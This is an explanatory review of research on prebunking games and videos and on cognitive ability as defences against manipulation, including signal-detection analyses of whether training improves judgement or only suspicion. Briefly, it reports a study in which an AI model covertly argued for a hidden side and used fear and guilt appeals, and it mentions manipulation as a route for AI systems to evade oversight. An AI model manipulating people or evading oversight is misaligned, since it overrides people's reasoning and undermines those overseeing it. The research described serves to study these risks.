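# Prebunking training and cognitive ability as defences against manipulation

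## What are the two defences, and how is protection measured?

Research on how people resist manipulation has looked mainly at two kinds of protection. Prebunking is any measure taken before people see misleading material to keep them from being misled, usually a game, a video or a written briefing. Cognitive ability, roughly what intelligence tests measure, is something people already have when they see the material. Would training or higher intelligence be more help to someone who has to judge persuasive arguments, such as a juror, a voter or an overseer? An overseer here is someone who rates an AI system's answers or decides which of two systems has argued better.

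An organisation that employs such people has a practical reason to ask, because money it spends on training staff is not available for selecting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a reason specific to AI, which is that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight if people began to lose control of them. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as manipulation and protection, and researchers have used both words to mean several things.

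### Manipulation and falsehood

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, divides persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, and it succeeds only if those hold up. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

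Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that are awkward for each. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, stresses that manipulation often works covertly. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call the nagging manipulative. People who design training can mostly avoid this dispute because they teach a list of named techniques. They use "manipulation technique" to mean a recurring way of persuading that does not rest on good evidence. Examples include the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others, the fake expert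 and scapegoating.

A claim can be manipulative without being false. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that a US health agency was investigating. Every word was accurate, but the headline implied that the vaccine had killed him, for which there was no evidence at the time. It became the most shared story on Facebook that quarter. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that the most troublesome information is often misleading without being wholly untrue. They also give an example of a plain error with no manipulation involved. The Associated Press had to correct a story saying that 500,000 ethnic Hungarians in Serbia had received a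 vaccine, when the figure covered everyone vaccinated in the country. Learning to spot manipulation techniques might well help someone catch the first story, but it wouldn't help with the second.

The consensus statement defines misinformation broadly enough to include both false claims and manipulative messages. That is sensible for public health, but in an experiment it can blur the difference between the skill of noticing that a message is manipulative and the skill of knowing whether its claim is true.

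### From a weakened dose to a list of techniques

The best-studied form of prebunking is inoculation, an idea that goes back to the psychologist William McGuire at the start of the 1960s. McGuire reasoned that people avoid arguments against their own beliefs, so an unchallenged belief is like a body raised in a germ-free environment, which seems healthy but has no resistance. He expected exposure to a weakened version of the opposing case to build resistance, as a vaccine does.

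*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 students, using four health beliefs that almost nobody doubted, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal. Before the attack on a belief, some students read a 600-word message that raised two arguments against it and refuted both in detail. Others read only arguments in its favour, and others read nothing. The attack was a message of similar length that made two counterarguments as strongly as possible. Afterwards the students marked their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale.

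With no attack and no defence, belief averaged 12.44. An attack on undefended students lowered it to 9.94. Students who had first read a refutation of the same arguments used in the attack stayed at 12.16. When the attack used different arguments, the refutation gave almost no protection, and belief fell to 9.96. The supportive message raised belief more than any other treatment before the attack, to 13.48, but gave little protection during it (10.54), so stronger belief beforehand was a poor sign of resistance.

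McGuire considered the failure against new arguments provisional. Refutation had helped against new arguments in two earlier studies, which left a gap of two days or a week between defence and attack. People may need time to find support for a belief after noticing that it is vulnerable. McGuire also doubted that results for undisputed beliefs would apply to controversial ones.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities and again found a protective effect. Two beliefs were attacked two to seven days after the treatment. Belief dropped by 2.22 points among students with no defence and by 1.40 among the inoculated, so the treatment prevented a bit more than a third of the drop. The advantage over no treatment was clear for a belief about investing in education but not statistically significant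 for one about antibiotics.

Most inoculation treatments since then have two parts. A forewarning tells people that someone may try to mislead them, and a pre-emptive refutation shows them a weak version of the attempt and explains what is wrong with it. The target has shifted from particular claims (issue-based inoculation) to ways of arguing (technique-based inoculation). Refuting a particular claim requires someone to know in advance which claims are coming, whereas a lesson on fake experts should help against a fake expert on vaccines or on pensions. The browser game *Bad News* and several short online videos use the technique-based approach. Such training can be passive, where people read or watch the refutation, or active, where they produce counterarguments themselves.

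*Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) classes inoculation as a "boost", which tries to build a lasting competence, and contrasts it with a nudge, which changes the setting in which people choose. An accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether content is true, is a nudge. Like cognitive ability, a boost is supposed to help people in situations that no trainer foresaw.

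### Intelligence and its neighbours

Cognitive ability in the strict sense is general intelligence, the name for what different mental tests share. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to do well on verbal and numerical ones too. Studies of misinformation more often use a quicker test, the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Its best-known item asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The test is meant to show whether people stop and check a tempting answer, which is related to intelligence but not the same. The three original items all need arithmetic, so a low score may just reflect weak number skills. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) therefore added four items without calculations in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*

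The same researchers also measured actively open-minded thinking, a style that includes reflectiveness and a willingness to consider evidence against one's favoured beliefs. They used a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as that one should always consider evidence that goes against one's opinions. The score therefore measures what people believe good thinking is, without testing whether they think that way.

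In the first of two studies by Hubeny and colleagues, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines. CRT scores and open-minded thinking correlated about equally with telling true headlines from false ones (.30 and .28). Open-minded thinkers were also slightly more reluctant to accept headlines of any kind (.15), though this link was weaker after the researchers controlled for party. CRT scores had almost no correlation with that reluctance (.02).

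Education and topic knowledge are also distinct from intelligence. Schooling partly reflects ability, but it also brings knowledge and habits, so a finding that graduates resist false claims better would not show that intelligence is the cause. Knowledge can help a person who reasons no better than anyone else. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people over 65 are better than younger adults at separating true headlines from false ones, even though they see and share more false information. Greater knowledge is one of several possible explanations for their better judgment of headlines. The distinction matters to employers because a briefing can teach people about a topic but can't make them more intelligent.

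### Three outcomes that can come apart

If training or cognitive ability protects someone from manipulation, researchers might see the person recognise a manipulation technique, judge correctly whether a claim is true, or keep to the same decision despite a manipulative message. A person may do one of these without doing the others.

Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique training builds the same kind of resistance as McGuire's method. McGuire strengthened a belief and then measured whether it held under attack. Technique training usually teaches people to recognise manipulation, and its evaluators ask them how reliable a message seems. Fransen and colleagues see recognition as a different process from resistance, because someone can know that information is misleading and still be influenced by it.

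The DeepMind experiments provide some evidence for their view. Participants chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side, while a comparison group read information cards with a similar slant. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people changed their opinions or agreed to sign a petition, so counting cues would have been a poor way to measure influence. Both versions had larger effects than the cards. Effects on opinion and action also differed in the conversations about food supplements, where the model changed people's preferences but had no detectable effect on whether they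 would pay for a trial.

People who can tell true from false do not always act on that judgement either. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng) describes an experiment in which American partisans distinguished true from false political information quite accurately when asked to judge its truth, but were as willing to share the false items as the true ones when asked about sharing. An overseer's task is a little simpler because the decision is the judgement of the argument itself, but an overseer may notice a trick in an answer and still believe its conclusion.

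### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose a course raises the share of false headlines people reject from 70% to 80%. They may have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, or they may have started rejecting more headlines of both kinds. A test with only false headlines cannot show which happened.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, distinguishes between the two possibilities. If false items are the signal, a hit means calling a false item false, and a false alarm means calling a sound item false. The theory assumes that every item gives the person an impression of how dubious it is. These impressions vary, forming one bell curve for false items and another for sound items. False items seem more dubious on average, but the curves overlap considerably. The person sets a threshold and calls any item that seems more dubious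 than that false.

Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the chosen point relative to the midpoint between those centres.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A negative c means that the person is quick to call things false. (Some researchers, Hubeny and colleagues among them, treat true items as the signal. That reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ alone.)

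Here is the imaginary course with two possible results, assuming equal numbers of true and false headlines:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% |
| After, result A | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 | 69% |
| After, result B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |

Before the course, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 1.05 and no bias. In result A, people catch more false headlines but also reject 42% of the true ones. Their d′ has not improved, and they have only become readier to call headlines false. In result B, they catch as many false headlines as in result A without rejecting more true ones than before, and d′ rises to 1.37, which means their judgement has improved. The value of c also changes in result B, because people call more headlines false, even though all the additional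 ones are false. A shift in c alone therefore does not prove that training has failed.

How much harm result A does depends on how common falsehoods are. If ten headlines in a hundred are false, the more suspicious readers catch one more false headline than before and wrongly reject about eleven more true ones. If half are false, they catch five more false headlines and wrongly reject six more true ones. Most of what people see in ordinary life is true, so the first case is usually more realistic, though someone who screens material already suspected of being false faces something closer to the second.

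Real data show that hits alone can be misleading. In the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues, participants correctly rejected 72% of the false political headlines and 76% of the false statements about COVID-19 vaccines, which are similar hit rates. But they also wrongly rejected 54% of the true headlines, compared with 34% of the true vaccine statements. Calculated from those averages, d′ is about 0.5 for politics and 1.1 for vaccines.

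Many studies instead report discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings of sound and false items. It is easy to understand and far better than using ratings of false items alone, but it can still mix judgement with bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, a gap of 68 percentage points. The other scores 98% and 50%, a gap of 48 points. Both have a d′ of about 2, so on this theory their memories are equally good, and the second person is more inclined to say they have seen a face before.

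The area under the ROC curve is another measure, which requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the bell curves. The ROC curve plots hits against false alarms as a person becomes more or less willing to call things false. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen false item seems more dubious to that person than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. If the theory's assumptions hold, the d′ values of 1.05 and 1.37 in the table correspond to areas of about 0.77 and 0.83.

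Studies disagree on whether inoculation improves discrimination or only makes people more suspicious. One reanalysis of the inoculation games found more suspicion and no better discrimination. However, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) found better discrimination across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants.

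A single d′ and a single c can hide myside bias, the habit of accepting claims that suit one's views more readily than claims that do not. A Democrat who accepts every claim that flatters Democrats and rejects every claim that flatters Republicans may look balanced on average. To detect this bias, researchers calculate c separately for congenial and uncongenial items and take the difference, which requires true and false items of both kinds. Gawronski and colleagues point out that the experiments in that reanalysis of the games had not varied whether items suited the players' views, so nobody could tell whether the training had reduced or increased myside bias.

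## How do the games and videos teach people to recognise manipulation?

*Bad News*, the first inoculation game, teaches people about manipulation by having them practise it. It is free, runs in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) describe the game in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*. The player starts as an anonymous social media user and works up to running a fictional fake news empire. At each step, the player sees a short text, a meme or a simulated tweet and chooses what to do next. Two meters show the player's number of followers and credibility. Both rise when the player makes choices that a real producer of misinformation would make. The player loses followers or credibility by lying too blatantly or acting like a careful journalist, and loses the game if credibility falls to zero.

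The player earns a badge for each of six techniques. The first is impersonation, for example tweeting from an account whose name is almost the same as a celebrity's. The second is posting content that provokes fear, anger or empathy, and the third is polarisation, which means inflaming existing tensions between groups. The fourth is floating a conspiracy theory, and the fifth is discrediting critics by attacking them instead of answering them. The last is trolling, or baiting people into a reaction, which draws on the earlier techniques. Players can always choose between a story against the government and one against industry, because the designers wanted the game to suit both the right and the left.

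*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* finds the parts of a classic inoculation in the game *Bad News*, which warns players about fake news and gives them weakened doses of manipulation techniques. The doses are weak because the stories are fictional and players know that they are tricks. The refutation is harder to find. McGuire's students read a paragraph explaining what was wrong with an argument, whereas players of *Bad News* have to work most of this out for themselves while making the trick succeed. Roozenbeek and van der Linden call this active inoculation. McGuire had expected active formats to work better than reading because arguing with oneself takes more thought. But a player who picks the more inflammatory of two tweets may learn why it spreads without thinking of an answer to it.

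### The first results

Players could take part in the first evaluation within the game. Between February and April 2018, about 14,200 of them rated the reliability of several tweets on a 7-point scale before and after playing. The average rating of a tweet from a fake HBO account fell from 3.00 to 2.30. The average also fell for a claim that rich bankers were manipulating the price of Bitcoin (from 2.47 to 1.97) and for an attack on the mainstream media (from 2.37 to 1.92). Ratings of two true tweets, about Donald Trump's border wall and the date of Brexit, hardly changed.

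Roozenbeek and van der Linden took the stable ratings of the true tweets as a sign that the players had not just become more sceptical, but this was a weak test because both tweets reported major news that most players already knew about. A player who had become suspicious of everything unfamiliar would probably still have trusted them, and the researchers acknowledged that familiarity might have affected the ratings. The study also had no control group, and the players were volunteers who had mostly heard of the game through the news. Players who had trusted the fake items most at the start improved by 1.06 points, compared with 0.19 for the rest. Some of that difference would have appeared without any game, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

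Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, added the missing control group. They randomly assigned 196 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes and had them rate 18 fake tweets, three for each technique, before and after playing. Reliability ratings fell by 0.45 points among the *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among the *Tetris* players. Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, was 0.60. (This differs from d′, which compares false items with sound ones.) If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 puts the average trained person ahead of about 73% of the untrained.

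The *Bad News* players also became more confident in their ratings (d = 0.52), though only if they had come to trust the fake tweets less. The effect ranged from 0.14 for the polarisation technique to 0.58 for discrediting. Basol and colleagues suggested that polarising posts might be harder to reject when they suit the reader's politics. However, all 18 tweets were fake, so the trial couldn't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

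### Does it help to play the villain?

Playing a manipulator might make people uncomfortable enough to want to defend themselves later, or it might distract them from the lesson. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (2025), using *Bad Vaxx*, a game about vaccines with two versions. Both have the same four characters, each representing a manipulation technique. Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, Dr. Forge is a fake expert, Ali Natural argues that whatever is natural must be good, and Mystic Mac sees conspiracies. The player helps them spread misinformation as their apprentice in the "evil" version and tries to defeat them in the "good" version.

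Across three trials, 2,326 Americans played one of the versions or *Tetris* and then rated 12 posts about vaccines. Each post was either manipulative or a plain counterpart on the same subject. For example, one manipulative post said that the government had wiped a vaccine database to hide a rise in injuries, and its counterpart said that the US database on vaccine injuries had launched.

Across the pooled trials, both versions led players to rate manipulative posts as more manipulative (d = 0.33 for "good" and 0.29 for "evil"). Discernment improved by 0.31 with the "good" version and 0.16 with the "evil" one, but the direct comparison between versions was not significant in any single trial. The "good" version had a clearer advantage on sharing, improving discernment by 0.34 compared with 0.11 for the "evil" one. Most of that gain came from people becoming more willing to share the plain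 posts. Few people wanted to share the manipulative ones to begin with, so there was little room for improvement there.

In the third trial, players also read 16 new headlines and said which of the four techniques each one used, if any. *Tetris* players got 47% right and players of each version of the game got 53%, a difference of just under one headline. Playing the villain therefore doesn't seem to be what makes these games work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the "good" version may be the better game. The designers wrote it first and adapted it to make the other.

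### Ninety seconds of video

The videos teach the lesson in about a minute, and viewers only have to watch. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five videos they had made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of an argument. Each one warns viewers about an attempt to mislead them, explains the trick and shows a harmless example that is fictional and funny, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers avoided politics so that viewers would not defend their own side.

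*Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes the scripts of six later videos, which show more clearly how the parts fit together. The video on fake experts opens with a definition, then gives the weak dose by introducing Dr. Trusmi, who holds a "GhD in cashology" from the University of Multilevel Marketing and sells business and health advice. The narrator then provides the refutation, explaining that anyone can claim to be an expert because the word has no legal protection. The warning comes last, as advice to check the evidence and not to rely on one person's credentials. The video on conspiracy theories warns viewers much earlier, telling them that they are being targeted right now. It then claims that "they" have tracked the viewer's online behaviour so that the viewer would watch.

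Unlike a player of *Bad News*, a viewer of the videos hears exactly what is wrong with a manipulation trick but doesn't practise anything.

### From recognition to trust and sharing

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran six laboratory studies with 6,464 Americans. Five tested one video each, and the sixth repeated the test of the emotional-language video a year later. People watched either the inoculation video or a video about freezer burn, then read ten invented social media posts. They saw a randomly chosen version of each post, either one that used the manipulation technique or a neutral one of similar length and content, so on average they saw five of each. None of the posts was on the same topic as the video, and the researchers blacked out the names and pictures of the supposed authors.

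People rated on 7-point scales how far they agreed that each post used the technique, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it. For the emotional-language video, they judged whether the post was "manipulative". The table shows each video's effect on discernment for each of the three questions.

| Video | Recognising the technique (d) | Trustworthiness (d) | Sharing (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
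| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Emotional language, repeated | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The effects on recognition are large for such short videos. The average viewer of the false-dichotomy video did better than about three-quarters of the control group (d = 0.68). The scapegoating video had the smallest effect, perhaps because its control group was already fairly good at spotting scapegoating. The gains did not depend consistently on politics, education or CRT scores. The gain in recognition was much smaller in a later field test on YouTube.

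In every row, the effect on trust is smaller than the effect on recognition. Averaged over the first five studies, the effects are 0.50 for recognition, 0.21 for trustworthiness and 0.17 for sharing. This gap may be partly due to vocabulary. Viewers who have just heard an explanation of "false dichotomy" are tested on that lesson when they are asked whether a post contains one, whereas the control group answers the same question after watching a video about freezer burn.

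Trust also depends on many things that the video did not try to change. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, an article from a British security research centre, quotes a test post whose writer asks why Americans should help "illegals" when they should be helping the homeless instead. A reader who opposes immigration may learn from the video that this is a false choice, because the country could do both, but trust the post as much as before because they still think it is basically right. Another reader may distrust the post because of the word "illegals", without noticing the false choice or needing the video.

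A calculation shows how much of the effect could be lost this way. Suppose that a video affects trust only by improving recognition, and that discernment in recognition and discernment in trust have a correlation of 0.4. If nothing else changes, an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations in recognition should improve trust by 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. The correlation is invented, but the result is close to the average that Roozenbeek and colleagues found. The effect on trust can be smaller even when the lesson works, because the lesson is only one of several influences on trust.

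Whether people share a post also depends on other things, such as whether they ever share political posts and what their friends would think. Many people share hardly anything. In the first study by Biddlestone and colleagues, the average willingness to share was 1.95 out of 7 for manipulative posts and 2.65 for the others, which leaves little room for a video to reduce it.

The order of the questions might have inflated the effects on trust and sharing, because asking people whether a post is manipulative could make them hesitate to share it. Roozenbeek and colleagues checked this in the sixth study by giving people the questions in one of three orders. Discernment improved on all three measures in every order, including when the sharing question came first. The researchers acknowledged a remaining weakness, which is that the manipulative and neutral versions of a post may differ in more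 than the technique.

### Six more videos, with weaker results

Biddlestone and colleagues used nearly the same method, including the freezer-burn video, to test six videos of their own. Their first study, with 1,583 people in Britain, covered polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The second, with 1,603 Americans split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, covered three kinds of bad argument. Whataboutism means answering an accusation by pointing at someone else's misdeeds, and a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position. Moving the goalposts means demanding a different sort of evidence after someone has supplied what was first asked for.

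Compared with the control group, viewers of every video rated posts that used its technique as more manipulative. Discernment was another matter:

| Video | Ratings of manipulative posts (d) | Discernment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Fake experts | 0.21 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Whataboutism | 0.22 | 0.16 (not significant) |
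| Moving the goalposts | 0.23 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Straw man | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Only one video in each study significantly improved discernment. But the conspiracy video (0.17) did almost as well as the polarisation video (0.20), so the contrast is smaller than the count of significant results suggests. People rated only about two manipulative and two neutral posts per technique, too few to measure an individual's discernment precisely. When Biddlestone and colleagues analysed the ratings post by post, they found small but significant improvements for all three videos in the first study. The video on moving the goalposts did not improve discernment in either analysis. Its viewers became more suspicious of the neutral posts too (d = 0.19).

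For some techniques, a video about a different technique helped more than the matching one. The polarisation video improved discernment for fake-expert posts by 0.22, and the fake-expert video by 0.02. For whataboutism posts, the straw man video improved it by 0.37 and the whataboutism video by 0.16. If people were learning to recognise a particular technique, the matching video should have helped most. The results could be interpreted optimistically as cross-protection, in which a lesson on one trick makes people more alert to others, but that would not by itself explain why the matching videos helped less.

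The test posts may partly explain this result. Several could have fitted more than one technique, and one of the "non-manipulative" conspiracy posts said that Exxon had known about the harm from fossil fuels and funded media stories to distract from it. As Biddlestone and colleagues point out, that describes a conspiracy, though a real one, so a viewer who had paid close attention to the video might well have marked it as manipulative and lost points. The question also used only the word "manipulative", without naming the technique, which may have made the lesson harder to apply. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier emotional-language video did well with the same wording.

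### Is it better to play than to watch?

McGuire's expectation that active training would work better has little support in the results so far, at least straight after training. *Bad Vaxx* improved discernment by 0.16 to 0.31, and the five videos improved it by 0.28 to 0.68 in much less time. The posts and questions differed, so the figures don't show that videos are better. Appel and colleagues mention a more direct comparison, in which a game and a set of infographics had similar effects. The game's advantages were that people liked it more and its effect was still there a week later.

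Games also need players who are willing to finish them. Appel and colleagues excluded people who did not complete the game, so their results apply to those who did. If less interested people were more likely to give up on *Bad Vaxx* than on *Tetris*, the groups were no longer quite comparable by the time of the test. A video can run as an advertisement and reach people who would never look for training, but they may not pay attention to it.

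### Threat, counterarguments and knowledge of tactics

According to inoculation theory, the warning makes people feel that someone could change their mind. Researchers call this feeling threat, and it motivates people to prepare a defence. They then think of counterarguments, which *Vaccination against misinformation* compares to the antibodies that a vaccine produces. Technique-based training may work more simply, by teaching people how a trick works so that they recognise it when they see it again. Psychologists call this persuasion knowledge.

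Threat is a poor guide to how well training works. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a review, cites a meta-analysis that found more threat did not mean more resistance. The review suggests that people may need a certain amount of threat to start defending themselves, and that any more makes no difference. That would fit the *Bad Vaxx* results, because both versions might have produced enough threat. But a threshold also makes the theory harder to test, because if training works without increasing threat, one can always argue that the threshold had already been reached.

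Biddlestone and colleagues asked people how motivated they felt to resist manipulation. All three videos on bad arguments increased this motivation, but the one on moving the goalposts did not improve discernment, the ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The polarisation video improved discernment without increasing motivation, and viewers of the conspiracy video ended up less motivated than the control group. At least in these two studies, the videos' effects on motivation did not match their effects on discernment.

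They also asked about counterarguing, but only against the video itself. The goalposts video provoked the most. In its example, a game show contestant explains why cows can't lay eggs, and a rival objects that the answer ignores a farmer who saw it happen two weeks ago. Biddlestone and colleagues thought viewers might have found some of this confusing or disagreeable. McGuire had a different kind of counterarguing in mind, so these results provide little evidence about whether people built up defences against manipulators.

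Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, compared threat and persuasion knowledge as explanations for a game's effect. For five days, people in China played the game on the messaging app WeChat, judging whether news about the pandemic was true and receiving explanations of the false items. Of the 280 people who started the trial, including a control group, 167 finished it. The players got better at judging news. In the analysis, persuasion knowledge explained part of the improvement and threat explained none. However, the threat questions asked how frightening people found news about future pandemics, which may differ from how vulnerable they felt to manipulation.

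For persuasion knowledge, Ma and colleagues report an indirect effect of 0.025 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.075. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, because the interval does not contain the estimate. A rough interval based on the estimate and its reported standard error of 0.016 runs from about −0.006 to 0.056, which includes zero. Persuasion knowledge was also self-reported, using statements such as that rumourmongers use specific strategies to attract attention, so a high score shows that people believe they understand the tactics. The *Bad Vaxx* headlines are better evidence that players learn about tactics, because people had to identify the technique. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* proposes a model that combines memory with motivation, in which people must also remember the lesson for it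 to protect them.

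## Does the training sharpen judgement or only make people more suspicious?

The early trials of *Bad News* included few or no true posts, so they could not show whether players had become better judges or just more suspicious. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart after the game, but were more likely to call any item false.

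Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare the loss of trust in true news to a side effect of campaigns that presented mental illness as a biological disease. The campaigns reduced the blame placed on patients but also encouraged the belief that mental illness is untreatable. Losing trust in true news can do more harm than believing something false. Someone who thinks that 5G towers cause COVID-19 may vandalise a tower, whereas someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may refuse vaccination. Most people don't need to be more suspicious anyway. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, which covers 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people are better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32).

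### Counting ratings instead of averaging them

The reanalysis used the original studies' ratings but did not average them. Suppose someone rates the reliability of 20 true and 20 fake headlines from 1 to 7. The analyst first counts only a 7 as a "true" response. If five true headlines and two fake ones got a 7, the first point on the graph is at 25% for true headlines and 10% for fake ones. Next the analyst counts a 6 or a 7 as "true", then anything from 5 upwards, and so on down the scale. The ROC curve joins these points.

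The area under the curve depends only on which headline in each true-fake pair got the higher rating. It therefore stays the same if a person becomes more suspicious and lowers every rating by one point, as long as no rating was already at the bottom of the scale.

Discernment scores based on average ratings are less robust. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) explains why, using Higham's experience of marking essays. He moved from Canada, where the average essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He had to re-mark his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%, which changed how he turned his opinions into numbers but not the opinions themselves.

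Higham and colleagues show that such a change can lower ratings of true and fake items by different amounts, which alters the difference between them. They imagine people whose impressions of true and fake headlines are one standard deviation apart (d′ = 1), and vary only how these people use a 7-point scale.

| Use of the scale | Average for true items | Average for fake items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
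| All points, no bias | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Stricter | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, no bias | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

Discrimination is the same in all three rows, but the difference in the last row is more than twice that in the first. The area under the curve varies by only 0.019.

Researchers in at least one study seem to have mistaken greater suspicion for better judgement. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) had 1,216 people rate nine posts before and after playing *Bad News*. Ratings of the fake posts fell further than ratings of the true ones, which looked like better discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data using the area under the curve, a measure of how well people tell true posts from fake ones. It had risen only from 0.82 to 0.83, which could easily be chance. Suspicion, on an index from −1 to 1, had clearly risen, from 0.11 to 0.25.

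The pattern in the last row could also distort the results. Basol and colleagues found that *Bad News* made players more confident, and confident people may use the ends of a rating scale more. That would widen the gap between their ratings of true and fake posts even if their judgement had not improved. The discernment figures for *Bad Vaxx* and the videos are also differences in average ratings, so the same effect could have inflated them.

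The area under the curve is less reliable when a test is short. Only two of the nine posts in that study were true, so each player's score depended on 14 pairs of one true and one false post, and a change of mind about one true post could affect half of them. The suspicion index is also hard to interpret. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that it rises if people demand more evidence before calling something true, but also if everything starts to look less true to them. In Higham's essay example, it would have risen without any loss of trust.

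### What happened in other experiments

Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a second critical study, by Hoes and colleagues (2024), as independent support for the reanalysis. Participants in Hoes's study became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. But the study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so it is only indirect evidence about inoculation games and videos. It does show that drawing attention to misinformation can make people doubt accurate information too.

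*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, provides more direct evidence, listing signal detection results for 14 experiments with *Bad News*. Suspicion increased significantly on at least one set of items in ten of the 12 experiments with results for it. Discrimination improved significantly in six of the 14 experiments, but only one of those gains was larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

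Some of the extra suspicion probably comes from taking the test twice. In one experiment, people who played *Tetris* also became more suspicious (d = 0.55), although the *Bad News* players changed much more (d = 1.40). More than half of the studies on the list had no control group, so their estimates of the game's effect include the whole change.

The one large gain in discrimination (0.45) comes from Iyengar and colleagues (2023), who tested 1,002 people in India. Participants rated two true and six fake headlines before the game and eight different ones after it. Everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the gain may have occurred because the second set was easier. To check, Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them. The average area was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change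 significantly either.

This result casts doubt on the gain but does not explain it. If the second set of headlines had been easier, the people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved, and they did not. The headlines were also older by then, and the sample was much smaller. Seabrooke and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.3, but they would have needed nearly 800 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

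Several of the other null results have the same limitation. Three of the experiments had between 110 and 198 participants, only some of whom played *Bad News*, and the estimated gains were between 0.09 and 0.20. None was significant, but pooling such small gains could reveal a clear one.

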